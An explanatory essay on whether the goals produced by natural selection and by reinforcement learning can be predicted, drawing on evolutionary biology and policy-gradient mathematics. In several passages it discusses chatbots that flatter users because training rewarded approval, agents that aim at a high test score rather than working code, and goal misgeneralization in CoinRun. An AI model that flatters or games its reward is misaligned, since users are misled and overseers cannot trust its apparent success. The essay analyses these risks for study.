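# Natural selection, reinforcement learning and how predictable their goals are

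## The two processes and what it means to predict a goal

Natural selection is the process by which heritable traits that help organisms leave offspring become more common in a population. Reinforcement learning is a way of training computer systems in which the system acts, a program scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Both processes produce something that steers behaviour. In animals it is a drive, a built-in tendency to seek or avoid something, whether or not the animal knows what it is for. In AI systems it is usually called a goal, meaning whatever the system's behaviour steers toward across situations, including situations that did not occur in training.

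Researchers disagree about whether anyone can know the goals of a trained system in advance. The case for yes is short. Nobody picked hunger or jealousy; they are accidents of an unguided process. Developers do pick what their systems earn reward for, so they ought to be able to foresee what those systems will pursue. (Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, credit a cousin of this argument to Zador and LeCun: machines that never evolved need not have evolved drives such as a hunger for dominance.)

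Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reply in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that training also rewards behaviour without specifying the goal behind it. In their example, ancestral squirrels with a slight instinct to hide nuts survived more winters, and their descendants hoard compulsively, with no idea that hoarding helps them reproduce. Nut-hoarding is a proxy, meaning that it went along with reproductive success and squirrels pursue it instead. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the same from gradient descent, the standard algorithm for training neural networks, which changes all of a network's parameters (the numbers that determine what it computes) a little in the direction that most reduces its error. They say it strengthens whichever internal mechanism most easily improves behaviour right now. They point to chatbots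 that flatter their users. Training often rewarded flattery, and the data fitted the goals "help the user" and "get the user to say you helped" equally well. The flattery is easy to observe, but they are inferring that a drive to flatter lies behind it.

Both camps accept that developers choose the reward. They part over how much of the goal that choice settles.

### Natural selection

The geneticist Richard Lewontin gave the standard modern definition. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions:

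1. Variation: individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behaviour.
2. Differential fitness: individuals that differ in these ways survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. Heredity: parents and offspring correlate in how much each contributes to later generations.

While all three hold, the population evolves. The definition doesn't require genes, organisms or a struggle for resources. Lewontin notes that selection occurs even when two strains of bacteria have more broth than they can use, as long as one divides faster. He also describes test-tube experiments by Spiegelman and colleagues in which bare RNA molecules, supplied with building blocks and a copying enzyme, evolved resistance to a chemical that slows copying. With the chemical present, the ordinary RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and the resistant mutant every 2.0 minutes. Without it, both doubled every minute.

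In nature, the criterion for which variants stay is reproductive success. Fitness is the expected contribution of an organism or a gene to later generations. "Expected" is meant in the statistical sense, so an organism with an equal chance of leaving zero or ten offspring has five expected offspring.

Godfrey-Smith, in *Evolution and Natural Selection*, sets out the simplest mathematical version, the replicator dynamics. Take a large population of two types, A and B, which reproduce asexually and copy themselves exactly. If A makes up a share *p* of the population, and the two types average *W*<sub>A</sub> and *W*<sub>B</sub> offspring, then A's share in the next generation is

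$$p' = \frac{pW_A}{pW_A + (1-p)W_B}$$

If A has a ten per cent advantage and a starting share of one per cent, it passes 99 per cent after about 97 generations, so a small, steady difference is enough for A to take over. Real inheritance is messier, and Godfrey-Smith shows that Lewontin's conditions do not quite guarantee change. If tall individuals have slightly more offspring, but those offspring are slightly shorter than their parents, the two effects can cancel.

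### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has four parts. The policy is the system under training, a rule (nowadays usually a neural network) that takes in a situation and gives probabilities for the possible actions. The environment is whatever the policy acts on: a game, a simulated robot, a folder of code with tests to run. The reward is the number that the training process assigns to the behaviour, and it plays the part of the criterion. The update is the rule that turns the reward into a change in the policy. In its plainest textbook form the update reads

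$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \alpha \, R \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here θ is the network's parameters, π the policy, *s* the situation, *a* the action the policy took, *R* the reward that followed and α the size of the step. The last factor is the gradient, the direction in parameter space that makes action *a* more likely in situation *s*. A large reward pushes the parameters far in that direction, a small one hardly moves them, and a negative one pushes them the other way.

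The formula includes the action and the reward, but not the reason for the action. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) base their account on this omission in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. They treat an AI system as a bundle of "cognitive patterns", computations inside the network that influence the system's behaviour, and argue that reinforcement learning strengthens or weakens each pattern according to the behaviour it causes. If grabbing trash earns reward when trash is near, training strengthens the circuits that produce trash-grabbing, whatever those circuits may do in other situations.

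Several patterns can produce the same rewarded behaviour. A coding agent might pass its tests because it aims at working code, because it aims at a high score, or because it has an unrelated goal that requires a high score. The follow-up post *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* points out that very similar or even identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different behaviour in use, depending on what motivated it. This is the same argument as the squirrel example, but it needs no premise about evolution. It does not establish that the unintended motives are more likely, because that depends on which patterns a network tends to form first, which can't be inferred from the reward alone.

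### Three meanings of "blind"

People who compare the two processes often call one or both of them "blind", and they use the word for three properties. *Undirected variation* means that changes arise regardless of whether they will help, as mutations do. *No look-ahead* means that each step depends only on present success. *No chooser* means that no agent selects the criterion or inspects the results.

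Other processes, such as animal breeding and evolution strategies, have some of the properties without the others. Evolution strategies is a training method that adds random noise to a network's parameters and moves them toward the noise that scored best.

| Process | Undirected variation | No look-ahead | No chooser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| Animal breeding | Applies | Does not apply: a breeder can plan generations ahead | Does not apply |
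| Evolution strategies | Applies: the noise is random | Applies | Does not apply: developers set the score |
| Gradient-based reinforcement learning | Applies only in part: the policy tries actions at random, but the gradient directs the change in the parameters | Applies | Does not apply: developers set the reward |

Variation in biology is undirected, but selection does not require this. As Godfrey-Smith points out, selection would also work if new variants tended toward useful traits. Changes in gradient training do tend that way because, unlike mutations, they are based on a calculation of what would improve performance. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another page by Yudkowsky and Soares, describes this calculation for a language model learning to predict text. For each batch of text, the algorithm works out how much better or worse the predictions would have been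 if each of billions or trillions of parameters had been slightly different.

It is easy to slide from there to the idea that gradient descent knows where it is going. An ordinary gradient step has no look-ahead either. The algorithm computes the gradient at the current parameters, from the current data, and nothing in the sum stands for what the step will make easier ten thousand steps later or for what the finished system will do once people use it. The replicator equation has the same character, since only present shares and present offspring numbers appear on its right-hand side. (The policy itself may look ahead. A chess program can search many moves deep, and its reward may arrive only when the game ends. The update that shapes the program still takes no account of what kind of player later updates will make of it.)

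Foresight comes from outside the process, from the people in charge. Mallen and Shlegeris note that companies routinely test a model on signals they kept out of training, then decide whether to release it and how to change the next round. Breeders do much the same when they work to a plan, but they do not always have one. Darwin also described "unconscious selection", in which people favour certain animals and change the breed without intending to.

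Some of the disagreement is about vocabulary, because writers are describing different properties among the three. Yudkowsky and Soares write that natural selection and gradient descent both "blindly adjust inner parameters". They are right that neither process looks ahead, but their own description of the gradient counts against calling the direction of its changes blind. Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology, calls the two basically the same process in *AI is found, not designed* because both are local searches, which again means that neither looks ahead. Boudry and Friederich are referring to the chooser when they deny that AI development is blind. The LessWrong post *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy* also emphasizes the chooser, likening training a model for a particular task to breeding rather than to natural selection. These descriptions can all be true, and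 the real disagreement is over what they imply about how predictable the resulting goals will be.

### A process with a fixed target

Richard Dawkins's "weasel" program, from *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), is a convenient test case because its outcome is completely predictable. The program starts with a string of 28 random characters, each a capital letter or a space. It copies the string repeatedly with occasional errors, compares the copies with the phrase METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL, and starts again from the closest copy. A random string of that length has about one chance in 10<sup>40</sup> of matching the phrase. In the run that Dawkins printed, the program reached it in 43 generations.

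Dawkins wanted to show that keeping small improvements is far more powerful than waiting for luck. He also warned that the program is misleading in one respect, because it has a distant target from the start. A string with ten correct letters beats a string with nine, even though both are useless gibberish. Natural selection has no such target. A trait partway to an eye spreads by selection only if it helps its bearers now, not because it is closer to a finished eye. Hamidi and Deacon (2025) draw the same contrast with machine learning in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*. They argue that evolution has no predefined objective, only the criterion of survival to reproductive age, whereas the objectives of artificial reinforcement learning ultimately come from engineers' decisions.

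Reinforcement learning resembles the weasel program in that somebody writes the criterion down beforehand. But the weasel program's criterion is a complete description of the outcome, so anyone who reads the code can name the final string, whatever route a given run takes to it. A reward describes good behaviour, such as tests passed, games won or a rater's approval, while a goal is a property of the network that produces the behaviour. To train a network the way the weasel program evolves a string, a developer would have to write out the desired goal in terms of the network's parameters and score each version by its distance from that. Nobody knows how to do this for a large network. The optimists' argument is strongest where the reward comes close to determining the goal, and weaker where many different goals would fit the same reward.

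### Repeatability and forecastability

"Predictable" can mean repeatable or forecastable. Repeatability is how consistently separate runs of the same process end with the same goal. Forecastability is how well someone who knows the criterion and the conditions can name the resulting goal beforehand.

In an invented example, a designer trains ten copies of a game-playing system, each from a different random start. The reward is for reaching a coin, which lies at the far right of every training level. The designer expects the systems to learn to get the coin. When she moves it, nine of the ten run past it to the right-hand wall, and the tenth gets it. The result is highly repeatable, but she did not predict it. She could not have discovered her mistake by watching the training levels, because going right and getting the coin look the same there. Experimenters found a real mismatch of this kind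 in a video game called CoinRun.

Biologists who study prediction have drawn similar distinctions. Hendry (2023), in *Prediction in ecology and evolution*, calls an outcome repeatable when similar conditions generate similar results, and adds that a repeatable phenomenon would also be predictable if we knew enough about the factors driving it. That condition matters. After nine runs, anyone could forecast the next one if the levels stayed the same, but before the first run the designer had only the reward and the layout to go on. A company that trains one very large model once is in the same position as the designer before her first run.

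Charlebois (2023), in *Quantitative systems-based prediction of antimicrobial resistance evolution*, proposes measuring repeatability with Shannon entropy, which is zero when every run ends the same way and highest when all outcomes are equally likely. For two outcomes, the maximum is 1 bit, and a nine-to-one split gives 0.47 bits. His "predictability" is a weaker requirement than forecastability, because he counts a process as predictable whenever a probability distribution describes its outcomes. He compares it to drawing from a deck of cards, where the odds are known but you are unlikely to draw a particular card twice. This kind of predictability is useful to a doctor with many patients, who can plan around a known distribution of resistance mutations. But if a developer has one model and 52 goals are equally likely, knowing the exact odds doesn't let them predict which goal it will have.

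The answer also depends on how finely one describes the outcome. Charlebois reports that in high-replicate experiments with bacteria, separate populations share few exact mutations but converge on the same genes and functional complexes. Similarly, Simões, Fragata and colleagues (2017), in *Predictable phenotypic, but not karyotypic, evolution of populations with contrasting initial history*, found that when they moved fruit flies into a new laboratory environment, the flies' traits evolved predictably but the arrangement of their chromosomes did not.

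Goals can likewise be predictable in outline but unpredictable in detail. Someone who knew only that winter starves squirrels might have forecast that surviving squirrels would have some means of getting through it. Body fat, hibernation and a hidden store of food would all have fitted that forecast. So would an urge to bury nuts, which works even though squirrels fail to recover more than 70 per cent of what they hide, according to studies Yudkowsky and Soares cite. Coarse forecasts are safer but, as Charlebois notes, they carry less information. A chatbot trained on users' approval will almost certainly do things users approve of. Whether it will keep agreeing with a user who is losing touch with reality is a detail that is harder to predict, and the one its developers would most want to know beforehand.

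## How natural selection forms drives, and how repeatable they are

Hoarding nuts and putting on fat both keep a squirrel alive until spring, so the criterion of survival alone does not determine which one a lineage evolves. That depends on which mutations arise and which of those persist.

### From a mutation to a drive

A mutation, an error in copying DNA, can change a protein or where and when cells make it. If those cells belong to the nervous system, the animal may respond to something a little differently. For example, a taste receptor might react to weaker sugar, or the urge to pick up food might outlast the animal's hunger. A single mutation can't add a desire for nuts, but if a small change helps its carriers reproduce, it can spread, and later mutations can build on it. The change reaches fixation when every member of the population carries it.

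A new mutation can disappear even if it gives an advantage, because it starts as a single copy in one animal, and an owl may eat that animal before it breeds. Under the replicator equation, any type with an advantage takes over, but the type in the earlier example already made up one per cent of a large population.

Patwa and Wahl (2008), in *The fixation probability of beneficial mutations*, define the fixation probability as the chance that a variant's share of the population eventually reaches 100 per cent. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane found a simple approximation for it. Suppose that each copy of a new variant leaves a random number of copies in the next generation, following a Poisson distribution with an average of 1 + *s*. Everyone else averages 1, so *s* is the variant's advantage. Let *P* be the chance that one copy founds a line that lasts. The line dies out only if every copy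 in the next generation also fails to found a lasting line, which gives

$$1 - P = e^{-(1+s)P}$$

For small *s*, the solution is close to *P* = 2*s*. A variant with a one per cent advantage therefore has about a two per cent chance of surviving, so about 98 of every 100 such useful mutations disappear.

Most new variants disappear early. Joshi, Halder and colleagues explain in *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context* (2026) that a new variant exists in only a few copies for its first few generations, so chance alone can remove them all. They calculate that a slightly useful mutation has roughly a 37 per cent chance of vanishing in the first generation. A larger population doesn't help, because the variant still starts with one copy.

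Viljoen, de Villiers and colleagues (2019), in *Establishment and equilibrium levels of deleterious mutations in large populations*, checked Haldane's rule by simulation. They put one copy of a useful variant into a virtual population of 250,000 and ran the generations until it had either taken over or vanished, repeating this 200,000 times for each size of advantage. The variant's chance of taking over followed 2*s* when the advantage was small and fell below it when the advantage was large. The rule can't hold for large advantages, since at *s* = 0.5 it would make success certain. In many real species the odds are worse. *Haldane’s formula in Cannings models* gives a more general version, 2*s*/ρ², where ρ² is the variance in the number of offspring. If a few animals produce most of the young, ρ² is large and a useful variant is more likely to vanish.

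Useful drives can still be likely to evolve, because the same mutation can arise many times. If it arises once a generation and each copy has a two per cent chance of taking hold, one will do so after about 50 generations on average. Luck has more influence over which of several useful drives evolves first than over whether one evolves at all. If a mutation for hoarding gives squirrels a two per cent advantage, a mutation for fattening gives them one per cent, and both arise equally often, hoarding takes hold first in two cases out of three. But if the fattening mutation arises four times as often, fattening takes hold first in two cases out of three, even though it is less useful.

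The order in which drives evolve can have permanent effects, because the first drive can remove the advantage of a second. For example, a squirrel that already carries enough fat for the winter may gain little from storing nuts.

### Why the drive aims at a proxy

A squirrel could in principle want descendants and bury nuts as a means to that end. In the online material for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this would take a brain with concepts of winter, eating and mating, and an understanding of how they are connected. The squirrel's ancestors had to survive winters long before they had such a brain. An urge to bury nuts required a much simpler one, and the urge could spread as long as squirrels that had it did better than their neighbours.

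Fitness is a poor signal to learn from, even for a clever animal. An animal tastes a fruit within a second, but the fruit's effect on its number of grandchildren appears years later, mixed up with the effects of every other meal, fight and illness. An animal that adjusted its diet according to how many grandchildren it had would therefore get almost no useful feedback in its lifetime.

The human taste for sugar is the standard example. As Yudkowsky and Soares describe it, nutrition correlated with reproductive success among our ancestors, and flavour correlated with nutrition, so sweetness was a proxy for a proxy. A link from certain taste buds to an existing system of pleasure was easier to evolve than a concept of health. It worked as long as sweet things were mostly fruit, but it works badly where sweets with little nutritional value are easy to get.

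In *The Past Explains the Present*, the evolutionary psychologists Tooby and Cosmides (1990) attribute much confusion to people conflating the process of selection with its products. Selection tends to increase fitness, but this doesn't imply that organisms try to increase their fitness. Animals use mechanisms that selection built in past environments, whatever environment they are in now. In *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992), they wrote that organisms are "best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers", a line quoted in the LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*. Yudkowsky later used the distinction in arguments about AI. The wiki page applies it to taste. If taste buds worked to maximize fitness, people with too many calories and too few vitamins would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers unpleasant.

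Yudkowsky and Soares cite experiments in which beavers plugged holes in response to the sound of running water but ignored visible leaks that the experimenters had silenced. If the beavers had wanted an intact dam, they would have repaired those leaks too.

Tooby and Cosmides work through a human case in more detail. Inbreeding harms offspring by bringing harmful recessive genes together, but people can't see each other's genes. For most of human history, children who grew up in close contact were usually relatives. Humans apparently evolved a mechanism that uses time spent together in early childhood as a cue to kinship and reduces sexual interest accordingly. In Israeli kibbutzim, unrelated boys and girls who grew up together in small groups from infancy showed little sexual interest in one another as adults, although they were suitable partners and avoiding each other did nothing for their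 fitness. Someone who knew the cue could have predicted this, but knowing only that selection favours reproduction would have led to a different prediction.

Tooby and Cosmides argued against biologists who explained behaviour by its present effect on reproduction. One of them, Robin Dunbar, had suggested that the varied social strategies within a species could all follow from a single underlying rule, such as rearing as many offspring as possible. This approach has had successes. Foraging animals, for example, come close to following the marginal value theorem, according to which an animal should leave a patch of food once its rate of return there falls to the average for the area. Tooby and Cosmides accept this fit but attribute it to present conditions still resembling ancestral ones.

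When an animal lives much as its ancestors did, a forecaster can roughly predict its behavior by assuming that it maximizes fitness, without knowing anything about its brain. When conditions change, that assumption fails, and the forecaster needs to know which cue the animal uses.

### By-products and drift

Tooby and Cosmides sort the products of evolution into adaptations, by-products of adaptations and random effects. A by-product is a property that was not useful itself but came with one that was. People enjoy saccharin, which contains no useful energy, because it activates a receptor that evolved before saccharin existed, when there was no advantage in distinguishing it from sugar. By-products also arise when the same genes affect two traits, so that selection on one also changes the other. Geneticists can calculate this change with an equation for selection on several traits, once they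 have measured how the traits vary together.

Random effects come mainly from genetic drift, the change in a variant's frequency that results from luck in who happens to reproduce. The same luck that removes useful mutations can spread useless ones. Joshi and colleagues give the standard formula, in which *N* is the size of the population and *N*<sub>e</sub> its effective size, meaning the size of an idealized population with the same amount of drift:

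$$\phi = \frac{1 - e^{-2N_e s/N}}{1 - e^{-2N_e s}}$$

In a population of 100 with an effective size of 100, a mutation with no effect on fitness has a 1 per cent chance of taking over. A mutation that lowers fitness by half a per cent still has a 0.58 per cent chance. In a population of 10,000, the same harmful mutation has practically no chance.

The border between drift and selection lies near *s* = 1/(2*N*<sub>e</sub>). Viljoen and colleagues cite estimates that some human populations shrank to an effective size of about 1,000 at their smallest, which would put the border at around 0.05 per cent (the exact factor changes for species with two sets of chromosomes, such as ours). Drift would then largely determine whether an inclination with a smaller effect on reproduction spread or disappeared. Hunger, fear of heights and attachment to one's infants are surely far above the border. Drift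 more plausibly settled minor details, such as how strongly people prefer one harmless smell to another, but that is a guess, and nobody can infer a preference's past effect on fitness from the preference itself.

So there are several ways for evolved drives to turn out arbitrary. How arbitrary they do turn out is a matter for experiment.

### Replaying evolution

In 1989 the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould asked whether life would turn out similarly if its history were rewound and run again. He doubted that anything like humans would reappear, and he regretted that nobody could do the experiment. Biologists have since done it many times on a small scale, and *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) reviews the results.

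The longest-running of these experiments began in 1988, when Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from a single ancestor. Every day the laboratory transfers a hundredth of each population into fresh liquid with a limited supply of glucose, and every 500 generations it freezes a sample that it can later revive. By the time of the review, the populations had passed 65,000 generations.

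All twelve populations evolved much higher fitness, faster growth and larger cells, and most reached very similar fitness. Their useful mutations fit the pattern that Charlebois reports, in that they affected many of the same genes but few were exactly the same change. But only half of the populations evolved much higher mutation rates.

The liquid contains citrate, which *E. coli* ordinarily can't use when oxygen is present. After more than 31,000 generations, one population began to grow on it, and its numbers rose several-fold. None of the other eleven populations had evolved this ability by generation 65,000, although citrate was always available and using it would have been a great advantage.

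Blount and colleagues used the frozen samples to test whether the ability to grow on citrate came from one very rare mutation or depended on that population's history. They restarted the population from 16 points in its past and replayed its evolution thousands of times. The ability came back only in replays that started from generation 20,000 or later, so some earlier change must have made it more likely to evolve. Later work found that growth on citrate would have been slightly useful in the ancestor, but better ways of using glucose were spreading too fast for it to compete. Adaptation to glucose then made the ability harmful, and further mutations made it slightly useful again. By then the competition had eased, so bacteria with the ability lasted long enough for more mutations to improve it.

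Someone who knew the selection criterion and the contents of the flask would have predicted that all twelve populations would evolve to use citrate, but only one did. They could have correctly predicted that fitness would rise in all twelve.

When researchers tested the bacteria in other conditions, including on other food sources, populations with similar fitness in the glucose medium differed considerably. This result is less famous but more relevant to the question of goals. Blount and colleagues found the same pattern in other experiments. Selection acted on the variants only in the environment where they evolved, so differences that didn't affect fitness there could accumulate. Repeatable performance in the original environment was therefore weak evidence of repeatable performance outside it.

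Blount and colleagues surveyed 51 studies of 17 species, including bacteria, viruses and multicellular organisms. They chose the studies for variety and judged them too different for a formal meta-analysis, so the survey describes a general pattern without quantifying it. Replicate populations usually respond in similar ways, but they diverge more in particular traits than in overall fitness, and more in genes than in traits. There are exceptions at each level. In one experiment, five populations of algae living under raised carbon dioxide adapted in two starkly different ways.

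Selection can also erase differences left by populations' separate histories. Researchers took bacteria from each of the twelve populations after 2,000 generations on glucose and moved them to maltose, another sugar. At first their fitness on the new sugar varied widely, because each population had adapted to glucose in its own way. After 1,000 generations on maltose, their fitness was nearly equal. Selection erases such differences less completely when the populations have been apart for longer or have lived in more different environments.

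Evidence from nature supports the same conclusion but is harder to weigh. Woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur from Madagascar, both extract grubs from wood to eat, but a woodpecker uses its beak and long tongue, while an aye-aye uses its teeth and a long, thin finger. This counts as evolution repeating itself if we compare what the animals do, but not if we compare the body parts they use. Biologists also usually identify convergence after the fact. Sabre teeth evolved in at least five lineages of mammals, but nobody knows how many other lineages faced the same conditions and never evolved them. In WashU's *Replaying the tape of life*, Losos says that adding to the lists of cases where convergence did and did not occur no longer helps, and that the question is why it occurs in some cases and not in others.

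Closely related species evolve in similar ways more often than distant relatives do, partly because they start with the same genes and developmental processes. Orgogozo (2015), in *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century*, reports that similar traits in separate lineages have often come from independent mutations in the same genes. Knowing where a lineage starts, as well as what selection will favor, therefore makes its evolution much easier to predict.

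All this evidence concerns growth rates, limbs and beaks, and bacteria have no nervous system that could produce a drive. Sweet taste is probably the best-documented case for an appetite.

### Losing and regaining the taste for sugar

Most mammals detect sugar with a receptor made of two proteins, T1R2 and T1R3. Cats are indifferent to sugar because their gene for T1R2 is missing a stretch of 247 DNA letters and no longer produces a working protein (Li et al., 2005, *Pseudogenization of a Sweet-Receptor Gene Accounts for Cats' Indifference toward Sugar*). Tigers and cheetahs have the same deletion, so the loss is older than the domestic cat.

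A meat-eater loses little when this gene breaks, so genetic drift can spread the broken copy through the whole population. If so, other meat-eaters should have lost the receptor too, and many have. *Major Taste Loss in Carnivorous Mammals* (Jiang et al., 2012) examined 12 further species from the order Carnivora and found broken T1R2 genes in seven, including sea lions, the spotted hyena and an Asian otter. The damage differed between lineages, which indicates that the gene broke independently several times. But a Canadian otter still had an intact copy. A meat diet made the loss likely but didn't determine when it would happen.

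Birds lack the T1R2 gene, which in other animals encodes part of the sweet receptor, yet hummingbirds live on nectar. Baldwin and colleagues (2014) explained how hummingbirds taste sugar in *Evolution of Sweet Taste Perception in Hummingbirds by Transformation of the Ancestral Umami Receptor*. They put bird taste receptors into cells in a dish and tested what the cells responded to. In hummingbirds, the receptor that in other animals detects amino acids, the savoury taste of meat, had changed so that it responded to sugars. This receptor combines T1R3 with T1R1 instead of T1R2. Toda and colleagues (2021), in *Early Origin of Sweet Perception in the Songbird Radiation*, found that songbirds had separately acquired a taste for sugar through partly different changes to the same savoury receptor.

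The drive therefore came back in outline when the diet made it useful, as a forecaster might have expected. Because the old gene was gone, it came back through a new mechanism, which used the receptor that the birds still had. This happened twice with the same receptor, which suggests that someone who knew about the first case could at least have forecast the second.

The difference in mechanism shows up in behaviour when the birds meet something new. Baldwin and colleagues offered hummingbirds aspartame, an artificial sweetener that most people find intensely sweet. It does not activate the hummingbirds' receptor, and they rejected it much as they rejected plain water. People and hummingbirds have what looks like the same drive, and on fruit and nectar it would be hard to tell the two apart. (A receptor is only part of a drive, of course. It also has to connect to something that makes the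 animal go on drinking, and much less is known about how that part evolved.)

### Deriving preferences from fitness

The replay experiments mostly measure repeatability. Forecasting a drive before seeing any examples requires a theory that predicts the preference from the criterion. Some economists have tried to build one. Their papers often describe nature as a designer choosing a utility function, the rule that assigns a value to each outcome. This is shorthand for asking which rule would outcompete the others over many generations.

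Arthur Robson applied this to risk in *A Biological Basis for Expected and Non-expected Utility* (1996). How selection treats risk depends on whether animals share their luck. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one type of animal forages on a hillside and always has two surviving offspring, while another forages in a valley and has four in a good year and an average of one half in a bad year. Good and bad years are equally likely, so the valley type has the higher average, 2.25. If each animal's luck is independent, good and bad outcomes even out across the population every year, and the valley type grows faster. If all the valley animals have the same good and bad years, their numbers grow by a factor of 4 × 0.5 = 2 over one good year and one bad year, while the hillside type grows by a factor of 2 × 2 = 4 and takes over. When luck is shared, selection favours whatever maximizes the average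 *logarithm* of offspring number, so it selects against shared risk more strongly than private risk.

This forecast about a preference requires no knowledge of brains, but the simple version assumes that reproduction is asexual, that parents pass the choice on intact, and that small differences in growth have enough time to add up.

Robson's *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* (2001) adds a limit on perception. An animal can feel only a limited number of levels of satisfaction, and it picks at random between options that feel the same. If the aim is to make as few wrong choices as possible, resolution (how finely the levels are spaced) should be proportional to how often outcomes of that size occur, so an outcome that is eight times as common should get eight times the resolution. Nick Netzer, in *Evolution of Time Preferences and Attitudes toward Risk* (2009), changed the aim to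 losing as little fitness as possible, so mistakes that lose more fitness count for more. Resolution should then be proportional to frequency to the power of two thirds, and the outcome that is eight times as common gets only four times the resolution.

Both models imply that animals will be most sensitive to differences they meet often. The models differ on how much more sensitive, because of a modelling choice that someone with only a general idea of selection might never have thought about.

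Luis Rayo and Gary Becker use similar limits to explain why satisfaction fades. In *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (2007), an individual chooses an action and receives a result, such as an amount of food, that depends partly on luck. Happiness rises with the result, but it has a minimum and a maximum, and the individual can't tell two options apart if they differ too little in expected happiness. Any steadily rising scale would produce the right choices without these limits, but with them, a scale that covers a wide range of results wastes most of its range.

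Suppose a forager usually brings home about ten fruits and can notice differences in happiness as small as one hundredth of its full range. If happiness rises evenly between zero and 1,000 fruits, one extra fruit adds only a thousandth of the range, which the forager can't notice. One extra fruit adds a tenth if happiness instead rises between five and 15 fruits. Rayo and Becker show that the best scale is steepest around what the individual can expect to get and flat elsewhere. In the simplest case, it is a single jump from the lowest level of happiness to the highest. What the individual can expect changes with their own past results and with how well others are doing, and the scale has to move with it. As a result, people get used to good fortune and compare themselves with their neighbours.

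This result is elegant, but it has two weaknesses as evidence that drives can be forecast. Habituation and envy were well known long before 2007, so the model explains them but did not have to predict them. It also assumes that selection has had time to find the best scale, that the necessary mutations arose, and that drift and by-products matter little. The citrate experiment shows that necessary mutations can fail to arise for tens of thousands of generations.

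Another limit of all these models is that they derive the *shape* of a preference but take its object as given. Rayo and Becker's forager cares about fruit because the modeller put fruit into the equation. We can't work out from the mathematics whether the forager cares about nutrition, sweetness or the feeling of a full basket, since those would all have produced much the same choices in the ancestral environment.

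### How much detail a forecast can include

Yudkowsky and Soares call evolved drives brittle and unpredictable. The evidence for brittleness is good, since sweets, silent leaks and kibbutz playmates are all cases where a drive no longer matches the thing it once went along with. How unpredictable the drives are depends on how detailed the prediction has to be.

A broad prediction, such as that squirrels will have some way to survive the winter, is most reliable when selection pressure is strong and lasting. When the pressure is weak, genetic drift has more influence. A lineage can also go without a useful trait for a very long time, as eleven populations of *E. coli* did.

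Predicting the particular proxy takes more knowledge. The kibbutz case suggests that it helps to know which cues were reliable and available in the ancestral environment. The birds' taste receptors suggest that it helps even more to know what the lineage already had to work with, which is why related species are a good guide. With both kinds of knowledge, a biologist might narrow the possibilities to a few, though which of them appears first can still depend on chance.

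A drive's response to something the animal's ancestors never encountered is the hardest thing to predict. The response may be highly repeatable, since one hummingbird will treat aspartame much like another, and it follows lawfully from the receptor. But a biologist who knew only that hummingbirds needed nectar to survive could have safely predicted that they would seek out sugar, though not whether they would like aspartame.

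## How reinforcement learning forms goals

Biologists usually have to work out long afterward how a drive evolved, but developers can log what a system did at every step of training, what reward followed and how each parameter changed. Goals don't appear in that log, so it helps to work through a single step and see how a goal could form over many steps.

### One update in numbers

Imagine an agent at a fork, where it can go left or right. Its policy has a single parameter, θ, which sets the probability of going right:

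$$\pi_\theta(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta}}$$

The agent turns right half the time when θ = 0, and more often as θ increases. The designer wants right turns, so she gives them a reward of 1 and left turns a reward of 0.

The textbook update adds α*R*∇log π to θ, where α is the step size, R is the reward and ∇log π is the gradient for the action taken. For this policy, the gradient after a right turn is 1 − π(right), which is 0.5 at the start. If α is 0.5 and the agent goes right for a reward of 1, θ rises by 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the probability of going right rises from 50 to 56 per cent. A second right turn raises it to 62 per cent. A left turn earns no reward, so it leaves θ unchanged. If the first right turn had earned a reward of 10, the probability would have risen to 92 per cent, and a reward of −1 would have lowered it to 44 per cent.

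Over many repetitions, these steps raise the average reward, *J*. The average is the sum of each action's probability times its reward, and a little calculus gives its gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\,R(a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a)$$

The right-hand side is an average over the actions the agent takes, so a developer can estimate it by letting the agent act and scoring the results, without working out how the reward depends on the network. The reward can come from anything that produces a number, such as a game score, a set of software tests or a person's rating. This makes the method widely usable, but the developer's purpose affects the update only through those numbers and the situations she chose.

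The plain rule is noisy. If right turns earned 2 and left turns earned 1, a left turn would still make left turns more likely, and the agent would improve only because right turns are reinforced more strongly on average. Most practical methods therefore subtract a baseline from the reward and use the difference, called the advantage. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a popular method, gets its baseline from a critic, a network component trained to estimate how much reward to expect.

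Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the company DeepSeek introduced for its DeepSeek-Math model, has no critic. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the method compares them with one another. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the formula for the case where a program marks each answer right (1) or wrong (0). With *G* answers, the advantage of answer *i* is

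$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Suppose a model writes four answers to a maths problem and only one is right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all four are right or all four are wrong, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that developers often sample far more answers per prompt with GRPO than with PPO, because an answer's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the others.

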